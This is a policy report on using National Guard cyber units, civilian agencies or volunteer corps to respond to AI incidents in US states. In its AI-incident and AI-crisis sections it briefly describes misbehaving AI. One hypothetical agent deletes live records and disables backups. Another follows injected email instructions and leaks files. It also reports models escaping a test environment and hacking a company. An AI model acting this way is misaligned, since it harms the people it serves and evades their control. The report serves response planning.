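# National Guard Cyber Units in State Emergencies as a Model for AI Incident Response

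## National Guard cyber units and how a state calls them up

The National Guard is each US state's part-time military force, commanded by the governor unless the president calls it into federal service. Since 2018, governors have sent Guard computer specialists to help school districts, towns and state agencies after ransomware attacks, in which attackers use malicious software to lock a victim's data and demand payment. Could the same arrangement give states extra technical help when an AI system causes or threatens harm, without bringing in the federal armed forces?

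*Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones* (Topping, 2026) describes a recent call-up in Nebraska. On the morning of October 9, 2026, North Platte and the surrounding Lincoln County lost internet service and many of their phone lines, including the sheriff's. County offices and the courthouse closed early, but 911 kept working. Officials disconnected software that both governments used and asked the state for help. Governor Jim Pillen signed an emergency proclamation that allowed a Nebraska Guard cyber team to join the response, which KFAB reported the same day in *Nebraska Governor Signs Emergency Proclamation After Cyber Security Incident* (2026). The Nebraska Emergency Management Agency, which runs the state's disaster response, coordinated the help.

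### The units and their numbers

The Guard created its first network defence teams in 1999 to prepare for the Y2K date bug, and the Army National Guard added a larger type of unit, the cyber protection team, in 2014. Around 2017 the Guard reorganised the older teams and renamed them defensive cyber operations elements. Every state has one.

An element has about ten posts. Its everyday job is to defend the Guard's own networks, but it can also help civilian agencies in an emergency. Forscey and Ruiz (2019), in *The Hybrid Benefits of the National Guard*, counted 54 elements across the states, three territories and the District of Columbia, and noted that the Pentagon does not mobilise them for federal missions. A governor can therefore expect the element to still be in the state when larger units have left. However, an element this small can do only part of the work in a big incident, and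 most of the Guard serves part time. The National Guard Association of the United States (NGAUS), the force's lobby group, requests more full-time staff for the elements in its fact sheet for fiscal year 2026, *Continued National Guard Integration in the Total Cyber Mission & Training*.

A cyber protection team is three to four times as large, with 35 to 39 members who train to defend networks. In 2019 the Guard had 23 of these teams, about a third of the 68 in the federal military's Cyber Mission Force. A team can span several states. For example, New York and New Jersey share Cyber Protection Team 173, which spent four days in February 2026 fighting a simulated attack on an electric utility (Durr, 2026, *NY Army Guard's Cyber Protection Team 173 fights computer battle*). So some members of a governor's nearest team may live in another governor's state.

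The Army Guard also has one cyber brigade, the 91st, in Virginia. DVIDS, the military's media service, describes it as having five battalions with two cyber protection teams each. When the brigade began, the National Guard Bureau, the federal office that administers the Guard, assigned it to manage training and validation for ten teams around the country.

Governors cannot call up three of the 23 teams because these are committed to US Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations in computer networks. In *Guard cyber teams key asset in cyber defense* (Soucy, 2019), General Joseph Lengyel, then the Bureau's chief, says the Air National Guard always supplies two of these teams and the Army National Guard one.

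The National Guard Bureau's *Guard cyber teams called in to get schools, agencies back online* (2019) gives a total of 59 Guard cyber units. These were 23 cyber protection teams and 36 units of other types, not counting the small defensive elements. Forscey and Ruiz placed the 59 units in 38 states.

The official headcount has hardly changed since then. Lengyel put it at more than 3,900 in November 2019. In April 2026, the Bureau's current chief told a Senate subcommittee it was 3,900 (Nordhaus, 2026, *2027 Posture Statement*). His deputy gave the same number on June 2, which is the most recent official count (Carden, 2026, *Remarks by Gen. Thomas Carden, vice chief, National Guard Bureau*).

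Forscey and Ruiz put the 2019 total of Guard cyber personnel at about 3,880. If that covered every unit, the defensive elements (540 posts) and the cyber protection teams (roughly 800 to 900 people) made up little more than a third of it. The rest worked in other kinds of unit, not all of which do what a town with locked servers needs. For example, the Maryland Air National Guard's 175th Cyberspace Operations Group combines offensive, defensive and intelligence missions, according to Peck (2025) in *Maryland Guard Cyber Teams Build Momentum in Protecting Statewide Networks*. A looser definition gives a larger number. In Defense Daily's *About 10 Percent of Air National Guard Personnel in Cyber Mission*, Lieutenant General Michael Loh, as director of the Air National Guard, placed about 10 percent of its 108,000 members in the cyber field, which would be nearly 11,000 people in the Air Guard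 alone.

State and local emergencies occupy a small share of the force. Nordhaus told the senators that in 2025 the Guard activated more than 400 cyber specialists, about one in ten of its 3,900, to respond to real intrusions into state and local government networks. A year earlier, Nordhaus (2025) explained in *The Posture of the National Guard* that the force exists mainly to meet Defense Department requirements, though it can also take orders to help protect critical infrastructure and other outside organizations.

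The training does overlap with what a town needs. Cyber Shield, the Defense Department's largest unclassified cyber defence exercise, brought more than 1,000 people to Arkansas for two weeks in July 2026. *Cyber Shield 2026 Validates Guard Cyber Readiness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Ramirez-Rodriguez, 2026) reports that they practised searching networks for intruders, analysing malware, responding to incidents, and defending the industrial control systems that run power and water plants. The programme also included some artificial intelligence.

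### Three duty statuses

A National Guard soldier sent to help a city can serve under any of three legal statuses. Dugas (2022) explains in *Cyberspace Multiplier* that the status determines what the unit may do, who pays it and who is liable for its actions. It also determines whose orders the soldier follows, which matters most for keeping the response under state control. The table draws on Dugas and on Forscey and Ruiz.

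| | State active duty | Title 32 status | Title 10 status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders it | The governor, under state law | The governor, with approval from the president or the secretary of defense | The president |
| Who commands | The governor, through the adjutant general | The governor, through the adjutant general | The president |
| Who pays | The state | The federal government | The federal government |
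| Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? | No | Generally no, though courts have disagreed about the Act's reach | Yes |
| Typical cyber use | Helping a city recover from ransomware | Training and exercises, with some help to civilian agencies along the way | Full-time teams working for US Cyber Command |

The adjutant general commands a state's Guard on the governor's behalf. On state active duty, the chain of command goes no higher than the governor, and no federal official has to approve the mission. The District of Columbia is an exception because the federal government, rather than the mayor, always controls its Guard.

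Title 32 of the US Code lets a governor keep command of Guard members while the federal government pays. The Pentagon decides what it will pay for, which is mostly training. Guard members may give civilian bodies some help during that training, but Forscey and Ruiz describe an unpublished Pentagon memorandum that sets strict limits on who may receive this help and a strict approval process. They argue that the law allows broader funding, because one section authorises federal money for training "or other duty" and another allows governors to request funds for homeland defence. On their reading, wider federal funding for state cyber work would require a change in the Pentagon's preferences more than a new statute.

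Title 10 covers service in the federal military. When the president moves Guard members into this status, a step called federalisation, the governor's command over them ends. In *Cyber Readiness* (2026), NGAUS, which lobbies for the Guard, complains that members in Title 32 status miss out on equipment, training and national missions that require Title 10 authority. It asks Congress to make moving between the two statuses easier while preserving the governor's authority. Easier transfers would presumably also mean that a state's specialists spend more time away on federal work.

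The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the Army or the Air Force to enforce the law inside the country, unless the Constitution or Congress permits it. The Act applies to Guard members in Title 10 status. Forscey and Ruiz treat members on state active duty or in Title 32 status as exempt. Dugas is less certain about Title 32 and points to two federal trial courts that read the Act differently in the 1970s.

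The question matters little in most cyber call-ups, because rebuilding a county's servers is far from law enforcement. Tracing and pursuing the attacker would be closer, but Guard teams leave that to others. Lengyel told reporters in 2019 that once they find a crime scene on a network, they hand it to law enforcement or call in the FBI.

### From the first request to the hand-over

A call-up begins when the victim asks for help. *Emergency Executive Order 25-08* (Walz, 2025) describes how this happened in St. Paul, Minnesota, where a cyberattack hit city systems on Friday, July 25, 2025, and continued through the weekend. City staff worked with the state's IT agency and an outside security company until the incident exceeded what the city and its contractor could handle. The city then asked for the Guard, and Governor Tim Walz signed the order on July 29. *Emergency Executive Order 26-06*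 (Walz, 2026), which sent assistance to Winona County after an attack the following April, gives a very similar account.

There is no fixed waiting period. Pillen acted in Nebraska on the day the phones failed. But the Guard usually comes in after local staff and hired help have reached their limit, as the Minnesota orders show.

The request goes to the state's emergency management agency and the governor, who decide whether the Guard should take part. Forscey and Ruiz found that in Washington and Wisconsin the adjutant general also served as the state's emergency manager, so the officer who coordinated the response also commanded the soldiers. Where the roles are separate, the emergency management agency has to contact the Guard. When ransomware struck local governments across Texas in 2019, the state's emergency managers telephoned the Guard, whose staff began assessing the attack over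 the phone to work out where to start.

Next, in most cases, the governor declares an emergency, which frees people and money that the governor could not otherwise use. Colorado's governor issued the first such declaration for a ransomware attack in March 2018. According to Dugas, it gave the governor the authority to mobilise the Guard and commit two million dollars to the response.

States differ on when the Guard can be called up without a declared emergency. According to Forscey and Ruiz, many state constitutions or statutes limit state active duty outside a declared emergency, which makes it hard for the Guard to help a town check its defences before an incident. Colorado law is broader and lets the governor call up the Guard when an emergency is imminent, and for training. Dugas notes that a declaration is customary for state active duty but not always legally required.

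In St. Paul, for example, Governor Walz used his existing powers to order the Guard's help without declaring a peacetime emergency, the formal state of emergency in Minnesota law. The mayor had already declared a local emergency. Walz does not always omit the state declaration. A 2026 wildfire order from the State of Minnesota activates the Guard in almost identical language and includes one.

The adjutant general then picks the people. Walz's order for St. Paul authorises the adjutant general to put whatever personnel and equipment the mission needs on state active duty, to buy goods and services, and to charge the costs to the state's general fund. It specifies no unit, headcount or spending limit.

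Depending on the state, the adjutant general may be able to call on the ten-post defensive element, all or part of a cyber protection team, or volunteers from another unit. Maryland took the last option in the autumn of 2025, when an attack disrupted part of the state government's network. Many of the Air National Guard members who responded had volunteered, Peck reports. They left their civilian lives for two weeks, and one crossed the country to take part. A state that lacks the right people can also ask to borrow them from another state under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, through which states lend each other staff and equipment.

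A governor's order puts Guard members on duty, but the network still belongs to the city or county, so they need the owner's permission before they touch anything. That permission is best given in a written access agreement between the owner and the state. The agreement would specify which systems the team may enter, what it may copy, who may see residents' data, and who bears the cost if a repair makes matters worse. The St. Paul order contains none of these terms, so the parties would have to settle them separately.

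Getting a signature may be easier than earning trust. A lieutenant colonel in the Colorado Guard told Forscey and Ruiz that people have to trust someone before they let that person do anything on their network. Guard members who live nearby and have already met the IT staff have an advantage in earning that trust.

Once inside, the team follows a civilian's priorities but stays under military command. In St. Paul, the mayor ran the response from the city's emergency operations center, and the state government technology news site StateScoop reported that two private security firms and state and federal law enforcement agencies were also helping. Guard members sat with city staff and strengthened the security software on the city's computers. The adjutant general could have withdrawn them at any time, but the city had the authority to decide which services to restore first.

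The amount of hands-on work Guard members do also varies. Major General Bret Daugherty, then Washington's adjutant general, described election security work in which the Guard assessed the network while state IT staff did all the typing. In Maryland, the airmen assessed the incident and advised on recovery alongside agency staff.

The team's job is to help the victim until the regular staff can carry on. Major General Tracy Norris of the Texas Guard gave the example of Jackson County, where soldiers arrived within 12 hours of a ransomware attack in May 2019 and restored the systems enough for the county's own technicians to finish the recovery. In St. Paul, the support lasted 17 days, according to NGAUS. Walz's order was to run until the emergency conditions subsided or an authorized official rescinded it.

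Some states keep Guard members on hand before an attack. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, set up a cybersecurity task force in January 2024 in which Guard members on state active duty work with the state's IT department and other agencies. They can bring in more Guard units if needed, including a full-time cyber protection team. On a smaller scale, Washington's governor once sent Guard members on state active duty to test a public utility's security, at the utility's invitation and with state money, equipment and software. Arrangements like these remove most of the early steps and let Guard members and IT staff get to know each other before an incident.

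### What counts as an AI incident

To compare responders, this report defines an AI incident as harm or near-harm that occurs when people attack with AI, an AI agent acts outside its instructions, or an AI system in use fails. The definition includes near-harm because a mistake that a clerk happens to catch one day can do damage the next.

In an attack with AI, criminals might use an AI model to find a flaw in a county's payroll software and write the code that exploits it, then lock the county's files and demand money. The county would experience this as ransomware, but AI would give the attackers more speed and skill. Matthews reports in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that security experts warn AI increasingly lets hackers outpace defenders.

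An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. Suppose a state benefits office tells one to remove duplicate records. The agent also deletes thousands of live case files, and switches off the backup system because it keeps restoring the deleted records. No outsider has broken in, and the agent has used only the access the office gave it.

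An AI system in use can also fail when no one has attacked it and no agent has exceeded its orders, and the failure can be just as serious. For example, a 911 centre might rely on an AI system to rank incoming calls by urgency, and after a software update the system might start ranking some heart attacks as routine.

Some incidents will fit more than one category. If a criminal hides instructions in an email, and an AI agent reads it and sends confidential files to a stranger, the incident is both an attack by a person and a case of an agent acting outside its owner's instructions. In any of these cases, the AI developer, the company that trained the model, may hold much of the evidence. The developer can usually see the model's logs, restrict the model or shut it off.

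The existing paperwork is written for attacks. Walz's St. Paul order lasts until the conditions "caused by the cyberattack" subside, and that wording would not fit the benefits office or the 911 centre. A governor could write a different order. Colorado's statute, for instance, allows the Guard to serve for the relief of the state and the protection of life and property, whatever the cause. The federal scale for cyber incidents, which runs from level zero (white) to level five (black), also ranks them largely by their consequences, such as a threat to essential infrastructure or to American lives. But someone in the state would first have to decide that malfunctioning software was an emergency, and that decision could take longer without an intruder or a ransom note.

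## The case for the Guard

The case for sending the Guard to AI incidents grows out of an older argument about cyberattacks, which Forscey and Ruiz made in 2019. It has four premises:

1. Towns, school districts and other local victims lack the staff to handle a serious attack.
2. Federal help is scarce, and the military part of it comes only in a catastrophe.
3. The Guard already exists, and governors have the legal power to call it up.
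4. Many of its cyber specialists do technical work in their civilian jobs.

If these premises are true, a governor has good reason to call the Guard when an attack overwhelms a town. They do not show that soldiers would do the work better than civilians whom the state could hire with the same money. To cover AI incidents, the argument also needs a fifth premise:

5. AI incidents demand much the same work as cyber emergencies.

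### Local need and scarce federal help

Forscey and Ruiz describe state and local agencies as badly short of staff and money, and state officials still see the problem. In August 2026, advisers to governors from more than 40 states and territories met to discuss cybersecurity, including the threat of ransomware against "target-rich, resource-poor" institutions, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA Convenes Governors’ Cybersecurity Advisors Annual Institute* (2026). A school district, for example, may hold thousands of children's records and have only a few IT staff.

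A town hit by a cyberattack might turn first to the Department of Homeland Security. In 2019 the department had 102 advisers who helped the owners of critical infrastructure, but only 12 of them focused on cybersecurity. It also had teams that could travel to a victim, though its leaders repeatedly said they could not give day-to-day help to everyone who needed it. In 2017, state and local agencies that asked the department to check their systems for weaknesses faced a nine-month backlog, and a later congressional report described a backlog of a year. Because these checks take place before an attack, the backlogs are better evidence of weak prevention than of slow emergency response.

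FBI agents come to an incident mainly to collect data and evidence, and someone else has to restore the servers. The FBI also generally reserves its attention for the most serious cases.

The active-duty military has many more specialists, but it built its cyber teams for other purposes. In 2019 the Cyber Mission Force had more than 4,400 people, who supported offensive operations, protected Pentagon networks and defended the country against foreign attackers. Forscey and Ruiz note that many of the tools and techniques its national mission teams use would be off-limits at a civilian agency. These teams also have no working relationship with local officials. The Pentagon's procedures for helping civilians were designed for catastrophes, so they don't cover attacks on the scale of those that hit Atlanta and Baltimore.

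Most of these figures are at least seven years old. The best recent support comes from *National preparedness starts at the state level*, an early 2026 article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It reports that the federal disaster workforce shrank over the previous year and that several advisory bodies at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) were dissolved. States therefore have less federal backing in an emergency than they used to. But the article covers disaster staff in general and does not show how long a hacked county would wait for federal cyber help today.

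### What the Guard adds

According to Forscey and Ruiz, the Guard has three advantages over these federal bodies: private-sector skill, local trust, and the ability to move between state and federal duty.

The Guard's cyber units get their skill from part-time members. Many security experts would not give up a well-paid job to work for the government, but some will serve in uniform for part of the year. Before the 2018 elections, the Washington Guard had members on call who worked at Amazon and Microsoft. Their civilian work keeps their skills current, and the Guard offers them training they could not get from an employer. In some units, members show up to train without being ordered to.

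Forscey and Ruiz cite an estimate that more than 100,000 members of the Army National Guard and the Army Reserve had "some degree of cyber competence" in 2015. That is about 25 times the official count of Guard cyber personnel. But a governor cannot easily call on most of them, because the Army Reserve is a federal force and a soldier with some cyber competence may work in an unrelated unit.

Calling up Guard members for their civilian skills can also take those skills away from their employers. In Federal News Network's 2021 interview *Governors appeal to National Guard for help with cyber attacks*, Todd Rosenblum of the think tank Third Way agrees that Guard members bring specialised skills from their jobs, but warns that some of them already work on the same problems as civilians. If a governor calls up the person who runs a hospital's network security, the state gains a responder by taking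 one from the hospital.

Guard units also have local trust, which is harder to measure. Forscey and Ruiz cite an emergency management rule that people should exchange business cards before an incident. Guard units already work with state emergency managers on floods and fires, whereas a federal team that flies in has to build those relationships during the crisis.

Forscey and Ruiz think the Guard is valuable mainly because it can serve either a governor or the president. It has long experience doing both. More than 50,000 members from 43 states helped with recovery in the 2017 hurricane season, and 428,000 deployed overseas on federal missions between 2001 and 2015. The drawback for a governor is that the president can take the specialists away.

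The Guard "already exists" in every state, but the cyber help a governor can expect from it varies. Forscey and Ruiz note that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had twice criticised the Pentagon for its poor understanding of Guard cyber units. They want a proper inventory of those units, more exercises in which states practise lending each other cyber teams, and capable units in every state, not only in those with big technology firms, such as California and Washington. A 2013 Senate bill that would have put a Guard incident response team in each state failed.

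### Other supporters of a larger role

The Atlantic Council article argues more broadly that governors, the Guard and lasting partnerships with private companies now form the "functional core of domestic resilience". Federal plans often assume that federal agencies will carry them out, but states do much of the work in practice.

The paper also argues that modern emergencies cross too many boundaries for a simple chain of command. A storm can cut the power to a hospital while hackers are attacking its computers. If every report has to travel up the chain and every decision back down, the response will be slow. The paper favours putting emergency managers, Guard planners, utility operators and hospital staff in one coordination centre, where everyone sees the same information and the people closest to a problem can decide what to do. It also calls for governors and adjutants general to help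 write national plans and receive intelligence sooner, and for Congress to fund shared state systems.

The article's evidence comes mostly from storms, the COVID-19 pandemic and large events such as the Boston Marathon. Jeanne Thorpe, one of the authors, co-chaired a Massachusetts task force on security at large venues, so part of the argument rests on direct experience. But the article describes no cyberattack in which a shared centre sped up recovery. It also reports that in 2025 the governor of West Virginia, one of the most flood-prone states, sent a significant part of its Guard to Washington, DC, at President Trump's request. The authors conclude that governors need dependable access to their own forces.

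The National Governors Association, which represents the governors of the states and territories, also endorsed measures in a defence bill to expand the Guard's role in responding to cyberattacks and make it easier for units to help across state lines, according to the trade publisher PubKGroup. In its *Governors Urge Preservation of National Guard Authority in NDAA*, the governors opposed moving Air National Guard units into the US Space Force without their approval, and called Guard assets critical to their response to disasters and other crises.

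However, the governors present the Guard as one option among others. At the August 2026 meeting, participants discussed working with "force multipliers such as their state National Guard and civilian cyber corps". A governor can consider the Guard a force multiplier and still send civilians first.

NGAUS, the Guard's interest group, also supports a larger role, but it has a stake in the outcome because more cyber missions would strengthen its requests for posts and equipment. In its fact sheet on cyber readiness, which supports a bill to ease moves into federal status, NGAUS tells Congress that the Guard offers deep expertise, up-to-date civilian skills and roots in the community. The fact sheet lists three call-ups, all successes.

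### From cyberattacks to AI incidents

No published proposal appears to name the Guard as a responder to AI incidents. The idea is an inference from the Guard's role in cyber incidents. Forscey and Ruiz do not discuss AI, and neither the Atlantic Council article nor the NGAUS fact sheet mentions AI incidents.

When people in and around the Guard do write about AI, they tend to discuss it as a tool. An NGAUS article on domestic response describes how the active-duty Army used AI software after Hurricane Helene in 2024. In ExecutiveGov's *National Guard’s Chief Data & AI Officer on AI, Disaster Response*, Delester Brown of the National Guard Bureau talks about using AI to detect objects and make predictions.

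Writers on AI emergencies have mostly focused on the federal government or civilians. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines the federal government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats. In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the retired Army officer George Franco proposes a civil defence programme with trained volunteers, local stockpiles and backup power. He does not name the Guard, but he argues that an AI-enabled attack could strike many regions at once and leave little outside help for any of them, which is a reason to want responders close to home.

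Federal guidance suggests that an AI incident demands much of the same work as a cyber emergency. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue AI agents. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that these cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. A team that handles ransomware goes through the same stages.

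In July 2026, OpenAI indicated that its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. A hacked organisation has to find out how the intruder got in, what it accessed or changed and how to shut it out, whether the intruder is a person or a model.

The Guard's cyber skills only partly overlap with those needed for an AI crisis, though. In *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI expects responders to find out why a system malfunctioned, assess what the AI could do next, contain it and repair the damage. Guard teams already practise containment and repair on ordinary networks. Judging what a model could do next is a different skill, and the institute finds that most people with the expertise for AI crises work outside government. Some of them might join the Guard, as the Amazon and Microsoft employees did. But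 those employees were on call for election security, and that doesn't show they could explain why an AI agent had deleted a benefits office's files.

States will have more warning of AI incidents, which will be far more useful if they have someone to send. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) includes a comparison with American state laws. In California, large AI developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 1, 2027, New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

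The governors' association's November 2026 principles on AI would make the federal government responsible for national and international risks and leave states free to protect their residents, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘Humans must stay in control’*. The Institute for Law & AI similarly thinks state governments or companies may be able to manage smaller crises, while those that threaten national security need federal leadership. The Guard proposal is most plausible for smaller crises, such as a failed 911 system in one county.

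### Three versions of the proposal

The simplest version is for the Guard to respond to AI incidents itself. A governor would call up a cyber unit for a runaway agent much as governors now do for ransomware. This would require no new organisation, but it would depend heavily on whether Guard members had the right skills, and they would need to practise. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a military institution comes to be built around the missions its troops train for, so governors who want a Guard that excels at cyber incident response should make it a standing mission. The same reasoning would apply to AI incidents.

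A state could also copy the Guard's structure without using soldiers. It would recruit AI specialists who kept their normal jobs, vet them in advance, train them together and call them up in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national AI reserve corps along these lines, with pay and job protection similar to military reservists'. That corps would be federal, so a governor would need a state version with its own budget and legal authority. A civilian reserve would not depend on soldiers having AI skills, but the state would have to build it, whereas the Guard already exists. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission wanted a different kind of reserve, a federal military cyber force separate from the Guard, according to C4ISRNET's *In a cyberattack disaster, DoD needs backup squad to fix networks* (2021).

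The Guard could also focus on connecting the responders and leave most of the technical work to others. Each state's Guard has a joint headquarters that commands its forces for the governor and includes liaison officers from the active-duty services. In an AI incident, the headquarters staff could pass technical reports to federal agencies, find out what help was available and explain the state's needs.

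Governors and the Guard already have regular contact with the federal officials involved. The Council of Governors, made up of ten governors appointed by the president, met in July 2026 with the chief of the National Guard Bureau and the acting heads of FEMA and CISA. The council has a working group on cybersecurity, according to the National Governors Association's *Council of Governors Holds 33rd Plenary Meeting at NGA Summer Meeting* (2026). One defence bill proposal the governors endorsed would have added guidance on how Guard units should work with the FBI, CISA and the state-run centres that share threat information.

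Guard members would need less AI expertise for this role, but they would need different contacts. Their closest federal ties are to the Pentagon, but one of the government's main pools of AI expertise, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of a civilian agency. The AI developer may be even harder to reach. A liaison officer with contacts at US Cyber Command may not know whom to call at the company that can shut the model off, so the state would have to arrange that contact before an incident.

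## The case for civilian responders

A governor who wants technical help in an AI incident could send civilians instead of soldiers. They might be state employees, volunteers from local technology companies, or members of a national reserve of AI specialists, if the federal government creates one. Using civilians avoids worries about soldiers in domestic roles, and the president cannot take command of a state's IT staff.

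California and Virginia both turned to civilian agencies in 2026 when they began to prepare for AI-related cyberattacks.

### California's cyber centre

Governor Gavin Newsom announced an AI Cyber Defense Program on August 10, 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program*, 2026). The program is part of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the hub of the state government's cybersecurity work. Its staff will use AI to find and strengthen weak points in networks and to respond to incidents. Newsom also told state agencies to give local governments and infrastructure operators better access to advanced defences, and ordered every agency to name an AI cybersecurity officer. He did not announce a budget, a staff count or a deadline.

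The program treats AI mainly as a weapon for attackers and a tool for defenders. That suits a ransomware attack in which criminals use an AI model to find a way in. It is less clear whether the program would cover a 911 system whose AI started ranking heart attacks as routine, because that failure would not involve an attack.

Newsom justified the program partly by the loss of federal help:

- The president's proposed budget for fiscal year 2027 would cut CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, by roughly $707 million, or about 30 percent.
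- In late 2025 the federal government stopped paying for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The center had watched the networks of thousands of state and local governments day and night without charging them, and is now moving to paid services.
- A billion-dollar federal grant programme for state and local cybersecurity is close to the end of its current funding.

Newsom is a political opponent of the president, and the CISA cut was still a proposal when he cited it. But these signs that federal help is scarce are more recent than the 2019 figures behind much of the argument for the Guard. They support hiring civilians as much as calling up soldiers.

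The cyber centre is older than the AI program. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), California's civilian disaster agency, runs it jointly with the Department of Technology, the Highway Patrol and the Military Department, which includes the California National Guard (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities*, 2025).

The centre's main advantage over a Guard call-up is that its staff respond to incidents as their regular job. When someone attacks the state government's own network, the Department of Technology manages the first response and the centre takes the complex cases. It also helps local governments and private organisations. In the year to June 2024 the centre added staff for digital forensics and incident response, and it has hired specialists in industrial control systems. It is also building a map of the systems California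 depends on, so that responders will know more about a victim's network before they arrive.

Even so, California's centre can bring in outsiders through a procedure called mission resource tasking when an incident exceeds its capacity. According to Cal OES, these extra people typically come from the Military Department, so one of the best-developed civilian programmes in the country usually relies on the state's military for surge capacity.

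The centre's workload is also growing. Well before Newsom's announcement, Cal OES estimated that its intelligence analysts would have to triple their output to meet existing requirements to analyse threats from generative AI. Those analysts had issued 111 cyber advisories in the previous year and often worked beyond normal hours.

California's civilian responders already have regular contact with AI developers, which a Guard liaison officer would have to build from nothing. Under a state law reproduced in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a large developer must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its most advanced models. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The company and the office will therefore have dealt with each other before an incident, though the summaries won't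 give responders an after-hours contact.

### The Suisun City attack

Suisun City, a small city in the northern San Francisco Bay Area, was hit by a cyberattack three days before Newsom's announcement. Malicious software infected its systems at about 5:45 a.m. on August 7, 2026, and affected 911 routing, police and fire dispatch, and city records, according to KQED's *Suisun City Declares State of Emergency After Cyberattack*. The city shut down its whole network, partly to preserve evidence for federal investigators. Its dispatchers took calls through the county's dispatch centre, and a city spokesman told KQED that emergency services continued without interruption.

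On Saturday the city council declared a state of emergency to get help quickly and recover the city's costs. The city worked with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and Cal OES, and expected private specialists to arrive. KQED does not list the Guard among the responders, though people from the Military Department could have taken part through the state's cyber centre.

The city kept its systems off until it had cleared each function to go back online. Jones's *Suisun City returns to regular operations weeks after disruptive malware attack* (2026) reports that the city needed more than a month to return to regular operations. The public regained full access to City Hall in September, according to CBS News' *Suisun City fully reopens City Hall weeks after malware incident* (2026).

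Suisun City's slow recovery doesn't show that soldiers would have been faster. The Guard supported St. Paul, Minnesota, for 17 days, but that figure measures how long the soldiers stayed, not how long the city took to recover. The two cities also differed in size, in damage and in how cautiously they restored their systems.

The attack probably did not prompt the AI program. *New California AI Cyber Defense Program* (Hernandez, 2026), written for the state's association of special districts, notes that the announcement came "on the heels of" the attack. But three days is very little time to design a state program, and Newsom's announcement doesn't name the city. The news coverage also doesn't suggest that the attackers used AI.

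The more useful lesson for other states is that the attack was ordinary. Cybercrime had already hit two nearby cities in 2026. In February, Pittsburg lost almost $1 million to a phishing scam, though it recovered over half. In March, ransomware shut down many of Foster City's services for more than a week. David Wagner, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that criminals see small cities as "easy prey".

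If attacks on small cities are this common, a state needs people who respond to them every week. Taking part-time soldiers away from their employers each time makes little sense. The Guard is better suited to the unusual month when several cities need help at once, or to an incident too large for the regular staff.

### Virginia's directive

Virginia Governor Abigail Spanberger signed Executive Directive 6 on October 23, 2026, after the AI company Anthropic disclosed that some of its agents had taken unintended actions on government websites, including one in Virginia. The directive's title, listed in the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Actions*, refers to cyber threats from AI and from "recursive self-improvement", the development of AI systems that improve their own capabilities.

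Under the directive, the secretary of public safety and homeland security must develop a statewide plan to prevent and respond to cyberattacks. The secretary must also set up a Cyber Consortium. The Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026) lists its participants as public safety leaders, emergency managers, state agencies, universities and private companies.

Virginia's AI Task Force must separately send an independent team to review privacy and security weaknesses across the state's connected data systems, according to *Virginia orders plans to address artificial intelligence cyber threats* (Potomac Local News, 2026). Spanberger had created the task force a month earlier, describing it as a "rapid-response" body in *Executive Order 22 (2026)* (Governor of Virginia, 2026).

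The directive also requires regular briefings with AI companies, researchers and regulators (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Virginia governor orders statewide plan to address AI cyberattacks*). These briefings may be the most valuable part of the directive in an AI incident, because state officials who have met a developer's security staff will find it easier to get a model restricted.

But the directive is mainly about planning, and Potomac Local News reports that it sets no spending amount or completion date. A consortium can decide who should respond to an attack, and a review team can find weaknesses beforehand, but Virginia will still need to decide who rebuilds a county's servers, because neither group can do that.

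The Guard is an obvious candidate. Spanberger's announcement doesn't mention it, but "public safety leaders" could include the adjutant general. The clearest sign of a Guard role is a bill the Virginia General Assembly passed in 2026, *An Act to amend and reenact § 44-75.1*.

The bill adds "cyber-related support" to the reasons for which a governor may call the Guard to state active duty. The governor would only have to determine that a state or local agency, or a private operator of critical infrastructure, needs the help. The support could include preparation as well as response, so soldiers could check a water utility's defences before an attack. Forscey and Ruiz found that many states' laws make such preparation difficult.

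The wording "cyber-related support" in Virginia law also suits AI incidents better than an order written for a cyberattack, because it does not require an attacker. Another part of the same section lets the governor use the Guard when an emergency disrupts "vital public services", whatever the cause. A governor could plausibly use either provision for a failed 911 system. Virginia could therefore have civilians write the plan and still give the Guard a part in carrying it out.

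### Volunteer corps

Some states can call on a third group, civilian volunteers. Michigan's Cyber Civilian Corps Act of 2017 lets the state's technology department recruit experts to help local governments, schools, nonprofits and businesses during a cyber incident. Volunteers sign an agreement that covers confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and the state checks their criminal records. The Act protects them from most lawsuits over damage they cause on a deployment, unless they are grossly negligent.

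In Ohio, by contrast, a 2019 law created the Ohio Cyber Reserve, a civilian force that belongs to the state's organised militia and answers to the adjutant general. The adjutant general also commands the Ohio National Guard, and so has both Guard members and civilian specialists to send. The reserve's members train without pay, but the state pays them when the governor calls them to duty.

A volunteer corps is attractive for AI incidents because it can recruit people who would never enlist. A 55-year-old AI researcher with a bad knee can still read a model's logs. A corps can also accept some foreign nationals whom the military would turn away, which matters because many of the AI experts working in the United States are not US citizens.

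The Guard's advocates reasonably reply that a governor can order soldiers to come. Volunteers can refuse, and are most likely to in a widespread attack, when their own employers need help too. The federal government also pays for Guard members' regular training, while a state has to pay for whatever training its volunteers receive.

### A national reserve of AI specialists

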